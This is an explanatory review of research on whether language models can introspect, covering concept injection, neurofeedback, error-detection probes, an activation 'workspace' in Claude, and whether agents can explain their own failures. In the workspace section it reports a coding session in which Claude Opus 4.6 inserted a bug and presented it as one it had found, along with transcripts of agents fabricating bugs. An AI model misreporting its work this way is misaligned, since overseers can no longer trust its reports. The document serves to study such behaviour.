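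Lederman and Mahowald also tried questions that more closely resembled the original one. When a thought was injected into Qwen3-235B, the model often agreed that another model had received an injected thought. In many layers, it did so as often as it reported one of its own. Even in a layer where it clearly reported its own more often, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time. It agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3% of its coherent replies.

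The model made each of these false claims less often than it reported its own injections in the same layers. A tendency to say yes to strange questions therefore seems to explain part of the effect in large open models, and perhaps all of it in some layers. The rest could still come from introspection, but the 0% false-positive rate greatly overstates how well the test distinguishes introspection from this tendency. That rate covers only trials without injection, which a model that answers "no" by default will pass even if every injection makes it agree with nonsense. It is also based on just 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

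### Noticing that something is odd, then guessing

Even when detection is real, the model may not correctly identify what it has detected. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments with 821 concepts, Qwen3-235B's detection rate reached 53.9% in the best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of replies.

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. Even without "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts the researchers had injected. If a model had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect near misses, such as "flour" for "bread". The guesses look more like the words a model produces by default. When asked only to "Name a word", Qwen chose "apple" with a probability of 97%.

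Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without access to its content, then come up with something to say about it. The researchers attribute any correct answers to the injected pattern, which makes the right word more likely. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour.

A further experiment supports the separation between detecting an injection and naming the injected word. Before asking the question, the researchers put the injected word into the conversation as if the model had said it. In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4, and in both models naming improved more than detection in every layer. When the word was in the text but nothing was injected, the models never claimed a detection. Correct naming also dropped sharply when the researchers stopped injecting before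 the model began its reply, as expected if continued injection supplies the word.

Macar and colleagues reached a compatible result using a different method. In Gemma, detection worked best with injections in the middle layers, while naming improved with injections towards the later layers, and the two relied on largely separate mechanisms.

However, a model could still have full access to the concept on some trials and none on others. All its wrong guesses would come from the trials without access, so they would be unrelated to the concept even if its right answers were genuine reports.

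The best evidence that a model can identify an injected concept comes from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. They removed the injected pattern, then asked the smaller Qwen model to pick the concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. The model had to answer with a digit, so an injection that only made the word "truth" more likely would not help. A perfect match between injected and chosen concepts would carry log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, of information. The model's internal choices, read near the top of the network, carried up to 1.66 bits.

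Accuracy varied widely between concepts. With the informative document, the model picked "programming" 99.7% of the time when it was the injected concept, but also 43% of the time overall. It almost never recognised "cats" or "bread".

Lederman and Mahowald object that such results show only that the injected pattern persists, not that the model recognises it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. The model carried the most information about the concept under a prompt where it detected the injection no better than chance. This suggests that a model can preserve information about a concept without noticing the injection or being able to report that it was representing the concept.

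### Neurofeedback

Concept injection puts a model in a situation that never occurs in normal use. Neurofeedback avoids this by using the activations the model produces on its own. In human neurofeedback experiments, participants see a live measure of their brain activity and try to learn what affects it or how to change it.

Ji-An and colleagues adapted this to language models, in work that Lindsey describes. They chose a direction in the model's activations and measured how far the activations for various texts lay along it. They then gave the model a prompt containing examples labelled with these measurements and asked it to label a new text. Models learned to do this correctly from the examples. Because the labels came from the model's own activations, success appears to involve reading internal states.

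The difficulty is that, without any outside interference, the text and the weights determine the activations. If x is the text, h(x) the activations it produces and d the chosen direction, a label depends on:

h(x) · d

An outsider who never sees h may still learn which texts get which label. For example, if the chosen direction happens to separate cheerful text from gloomy text, the model or any other reader can label a new text correctly by judging its mood.

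Singh and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on the same task with access only to the text. The classifiers matched the models' predictions, so the task does not require privileged access. The models may still have used their activations in some special way, but these results give no reason to think so. Concept injection has an advantage here. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the text is the same with and without injection, so a reader of the text alone can do no better than chance.

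In the other half of the neurofeedback work, models learned to shift their own activations along a chosen direction. Lindsey points out that the prompt indicated what kind of text the model should produce. The shift could therefore be a side effect of preparing to write such text, even when the researchers replaced the model's output.

Lindsey tried to reduce this problem by asking Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The models copied the same sentence whatever the instruction, but their activations resembled the pattern for aquariums more closely when they were told to think about aquariums than when they were told not to. Even when they were told not to, the resemblance was usually above the level for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had about the same effect as telling the models to do so. Mentioning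 aquariums in a positive or negative sentence had much less effect, or none.

Every model in the study showed this difference, including those that were poor at detecting injected thoughts. In Opus 4.1, the trace of the word disappeared by the last layer, so the model represented the word without being pushed to say it. This shows some control over internal states, but controlling a state does not require observing it, just as a person can raise their blood pressure by running upstairs without being able to tell what it is.

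### Internal tampering and odd input

Singh and colleagues also hold that a test of introspection must require second-order computation. A first-order representation is about the task or the world, such as bread, while a second-order representation is about another representation, such as the fact that the model is currently representing bread. Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation is similar. Singh and colleagues add that good performance is never enough to establish second-order computation, because the first-order and second-order explanations must also predict different results in the experiment.

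The rival first-order explanation for how a model detects injected thoughts is that it has a general mechanism for detecting anything out of place. Such a mechanism would be useful for reading ordinary text, for example to notice a sentence about bananas in an article about the Great Wall of China. A model with only this mechanism would react to an injected pattern but could not distinguish it from strange input, whereas a model that monitored its own processing should be able to.

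Singh and colleagues found that models could not reliably tell whether their internal states had been tampered with or their input had been manipulated. They conclude that models that detect tampering are responding to anomalies in general, and that there is not yet enough evidence that language models monitor their own processing.

Two findings from the other experiments fit this explanation. First, models that guess "apple" have detected that something is wrong without identifying what it is. Second, several of the evidence carriers that Macar and colleagues found in Gemma respond to interjections and abrupt changes of tone in ordinary text, as expected if the model reuses a mechanism for detecting surprising text.

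Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that changing the input also changes the activations. A model that confuses the two may have access to its internal state and be mistaken only about what caused it, as people are when they take a remembered dream for something that happened. This reply defends the claim of access but not the stronger claim of second-order monitoring, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not make. They describe their result as the model reporting an intervention, which a first-order process could do by reading a representation that has persisted.

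One of Lindsey's experiments partly answers Singh and colleagues. Claude models read a sentence while Lindsey injected an unrelated concept into their activations over the same words. The models could often give the injected concept when asked what word they were thinking about, and could copy the sentence exactly when asked to repeat it. All the models did this well above chance, so injection had not simply made them misread the text. However, the prompt specified which of the two the model should retrieve, so the experiment did not test whether a model that notices something strange can work out for itself whether the cause is in the text or in its own activations.

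### The Eleos AI review

Derek Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026) reviews a year of this research for Eleos AI, an organisation that studies the welfare of AI systems. Shiller repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection. The review also looks at how the accuracy of a model's answers relates to its habit of denying that AIs have mental states. Macar and colleagues' experiment with refusals suggests that this habit could hide a real ability to introspect.

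Shiller describes the results as "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. Shiller thinks the results generally undermine the case for introspection, but that a definite conclusion is not yet possible. This judgement depends partly on where the burden of proof lies. Shiller assumes that current training methods should not be expected to produce introspection, so a simpler explanation that covers most of the evidence is enough to cast doubt on the rest. Someone who thought training would probably produce some self-monitoring could read the same mixed results more favourably.

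The most plausible candidates for introspection are closed models, and outside researchers can't inject concepts into these or read their activations. Similar behaviour in open models turns out to have other explanations, and Shiller argues that researchers inside the companies now have to show that their models are different. Lindsey's published controls do not settle whether Claude is different. Injection did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions, but Lindsey reports only the answers and not the shift in log odds, the measure on which some open models failed.

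## Whether an agent's account of its failure reflects what happened inside it

Concept injection tests whether a model notices an artificial disturbance, whereas an agent that has failed has to explain something it did itself. It can write a useful note, such as "I overlooked the price", from the log alone, as an outsider could. The usefulness of a note therefore doesn't show whether the agent drew on anything besides the log.

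### A verdict before the request to check

The best evidence that something more goes into an agent's account of its failure comes from *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, April 2026). In this study, Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. A new prompt then showed the model the question with its own answer and asked if the answer was correct, Y or N. After replying, the model answered the question again.

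Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model approved 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It nearly always changed the wrong answers it rejected, and about a third of the new answers were right. Part of the gain may come from extra reasoning, since the first prompt forbade reasoning and the second answers often included it.

The researchers recorded the activations at the line break just after the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so these activations can't depend on the request to check the answer, which comes later. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict what the model would do. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

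| To be predicted, for wrong answers | From the model's output | From its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model rejects the answer | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether it changes the answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the changed answer is right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The "output" column combines signals such as the model's stated confidence and the probabilities of the words it wrote. The activations contained information about errors that these signals left out. In the first row, the activations may simply be a step towards the verdict, since the same network went on to produce it, which makes that result less surprising. The last row matters more for self-correction, but the effect is modest, with the probe ranking a repairable error above an unrepairable one 61% of the time. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the corresponding scores were 0.774 from the activations and 0.568 from the output.

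Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the signal affects the verdict. On 1,000 questions, they replaced the model's internal representation of the answer's words with an average over other answers. The model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by the statistic d′, fell from 1.17 to 0.09, where 0 means no ability. Restoring only the original activations at the line break, in a middle layer, brought d′ back to 0.89. Removing those activations from an otherwise intact model had no effect, apparently because the last word of the answer carries the same signal. The results are good evidence that the line break carries information the verdict depends on. They are weaker evidence that it carries a finished judgement, because the restored activations may also have passed information about the answer itself to later layers.

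Kumaran and colleagues compare the signal to recognition rather than recall. A person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong, whether the suggestion is their own or someone else's. Gemma could also recognise errors that weren't its own. When the researchers showed it wrong answers written by GPT-4o and labelled as a candidate's, a probe scored 0.81 to 0.86 at predicting whether Gemma could supply the right answer, higher than for Gemma's own errors. So the model's internal judgement of an answer does inform its review, but it is a judgement of the text in front of the model and need not contain any trace of how the model produced that text.

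### Explanations that miss the cause

A model can also give a sensible explanation that does not match its own processing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and the network combined the two results to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is correct, but anyone who learned it at school could give the same explanation without knowing how the model computed the sum.

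A reasoning trace can leave out a cause of the model's answer, even though the model writes the trace before answering. *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. An agent that later reflects on such a trace works from an incomplete record. If it chose the $24 charger because of a "customers' favourite" badge but its trace discussed only the plug, its reflection will probably discuss the plug rather than the badge.

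Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, compared six models' explanations of their errors with their accuracy in separate sessions. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 had written short answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The models had to match each answer to an age and gender. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and several models usually assigned it to one of the adults. Lee then told each model the correct matches, asked what had led to its choices, and counted the explanations that mentioned stereotypes. The accuracy and confidence figures come from sessions with no added context, while the explanations come from those sessions and two variants.

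| Model | Matches correct | Stated confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Guessing would get a third of the matches right. DeepSeek V4 criticised itself most and had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. Lee concludes that how well a model diagnoses itself does not correspond to how well it judges, but this conclusion rests on one model and three short texts. Among the other five models, the three more accurate ones mentioned stereotypes more often than the two less accurate ones, although they had fewer errors to explain.

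DeepSeek's explanation may also have been true. It assigned the teenager's answer to an adult in 38 of 42 sessions, as a model relying on stereotypes would. But it gave the explanation only after learning the right answers, when any reader could have worked out the same thing. The study is a good reason not to treat an eloquent admission of error as a sign of reliability, but it can't establish whether DeepSeek's explanation described its processing.

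### Which states Claude can report

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which suggests why a model might describe some of its processing accurately and miss the rest. The researchers looked for activation patterns that make Claude more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the activations there affects the final layer:

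J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

h(ℓ, t) stands for the activations at layer ℓ and text position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in a thousand texts, so it captures which words an activation pattern generally makes the model more likely to produce. Applying J(ℓ) to the activations at one point gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call the combinations of a few such word patterns the J-space. They argue that it works like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a small store of information that many other processes can access.

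In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently chose a sport. "Soccer" appeared high on the list just before it answered, and when the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby one, Claude named rugby. They then split each concept's pattern into a part inside the workspace and a remainder. The workspace part accounted for only 6% to 7% of a pattern's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. Most of what the network represents therefore seems to have little direct influence on what it reports.

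A test on line lengths is closer to the problem of explaining one's own actions. When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks them at about the right column, so it must be keeping track of their length. Yet almost no numbers appeared in the workspace while it did this, and the line breaks did not move when the researchers swapped the counts there. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was. In one case Claude answered 46, but it answered 65 after they replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties.

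Claude's original answer was correct, but it depended on a representation that the question had activated and that Claude had not needed for breaking the line. Similarly, an agent asked about its purchase might retrieve the price and report it correctly without having used it when choosing. A correct report of a fact is therefore weak evidence that the fact influenced the action.

This might also explain the schoolbook account of addition, if the steps of adding two numbers happen outside the workspace. Some arithmetic does pass through it. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the list in that order at successive layers. But in other tests, swapping number words often failed, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or their method misses them. The method also covers only concepts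 whose name is a single token.

The workspace, which is read from the model's activations, can contain things that the model leaves out of its account. The researchers made Claude begin a reply by choosing the option it had earlier rejected, such as favoring cheaper food over animal welfare. The word "BUT" became prominent in the workspace, yet in 88% of cases Claude went on to argue for the option. In a coding session, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug, inserted one itself and presented it as one it had found. "Panic" appeared in the workspace when it changed course, and "fake" appeared before its text contained any hint of deception.

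Training a model to reflect can change these states. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it on reflections grounded in written principles. They then gave it 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a bug and made one up, and asked for a progress summary without prompting reflection. On a scale from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting it as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed 176 word patterns related to ethics and reflection from the workspace, the score rose to 0.22. Most of the improvement in the model's account therefore came from states that the training had added. But the training taught the model principles of honesty, and a model can become more honest about what is in the transcript without observing itself any better.

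### One transcript, two reviewers

An experiment could separate reading a log from observing oneself. Two equally able models, M and N, would attempt the same tasks, and each would then explain every failure, its own and the other's. Let A(M, N) be the share of N's failures that M explains correctly. The benefit of having produced the transcript is:

benefit = ½[A(M, M) − A(N, M)] + ½[A(N, N) − A(M, N)]

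The comparison must include both models' transcripts because no two models review equally well. Suppose M correctly explains 70% of failures and N explains 60%, whichever model produced them. M then scores 10 points higher than N on M's transcripts, but N scores 10 points lower than M on its own, so the average benefit of reviewing one's own transcripts is zero. This is the right result, since neither model explains its own failures better than the other's. A positive result would still require a comparison with a nearly identical model, since similar models can predict each other without introspection.

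The correct explanation has to come from outside the log. Researchers could rerun the charger choice with either the rating or the price changed, and see which change leads to a different purchase, to find out whether the rating outweighed the price. They should also test M in the original conversation, where its earlier activations are still available, and in a new prompt that contains only the log.

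Both reviewers should see the transcript under the same label, because the label can make a large difference. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) planted false steps such as 5 × 16 = 96 in models' reasoning and asked the models to check that reasoning. In some conditions, the prompt also repeated the false step as a message from the user, a tool result or a stored memory. Across 30 mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the false step when it appeared only as the model's own thought, but did so in 87% of them when the step also appeared as a memory. The repetition may explain part of the difference, since it also drew attention to the claim. In a test with Qwen2.5-72B, setting the claim apart without a label produced some of the improvement, and adding the label produced more.

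The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the false step, so failing to mention an error doesn't prove that the error affected the result. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) had found a similar gap in 14 open models, which often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct in outside input. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) gives the average "blind spot" rate as 64.5%. If M reviewed its transcript as its own work and N reviewed the same transcript as someone else's, this blind spot could hide a real benefit of self-knowledge.

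### What the nearest studies found

No published study appears to have run this comparison on complete agent transcripts. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) has the closest design, but it uses single answers to exam questions. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B learned to predict whether their own and each other's answers were right. Qwen predicted better than Llama on both sets, including Llama's own answers, apparently because it had more knowledge of the material. A version that hid the answers to reduce this advantage also gave little sign of self-knowledge.

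*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of longer work, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written and that contained 150 planted errors. Reviews by the same model scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original session on F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Access to the conversation that produced the work therefore brought no detectable benefit. The best outside reviewer, GPT-5.4, did not differ significantly from Claude in a new session.

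These results provide little evidence about introspection, because Claude had not made the planted errors and had no internal cause to report. The origin of some of its review records is also uncertain. The clearer, practical finding is that one review by each kind of model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude in new sessions. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come as much from GPT-5.4's ability as from the difference between the models.

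The small model Qwen 2.5-3B showed no sign of treating its own reasoning differently from reasoning that came from elsewhere. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers took correct solutions the model had written and put a wrong final answer after the steps. The model accepted the wrong answer 69% of the time, compared with 63% when the steps came from elsewhere.

Studies of how well models predict their own behaviour disagree. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations had an advantage over those of an outside model, even when the outside model was stronger. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on each other's behaviour as well as their own, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. An explanation can convey a model's habits of judgement without describing what led to a particular decision, which would account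 for both results.

Some evidence suggests that a model's activations contain information an outsider lacks, at least about facts. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Some probes used the model's own activations, and others used those of a different model reading the same question. Across all questions, the model's own activations had little or no advantage over the best outside source. But the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so one model's chances of success were a good guide to the other's.

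Ashuach and colleagues found that, on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. They suggest that the advantage comes from each model's memory for facts. The probes read this information directly, but a model may be unable to report it. If it can, an agent would have most to add to its log when it had misremembered a fact, such as which plug the user's phone takes, and least when it had reasoned badly from prices on the page.
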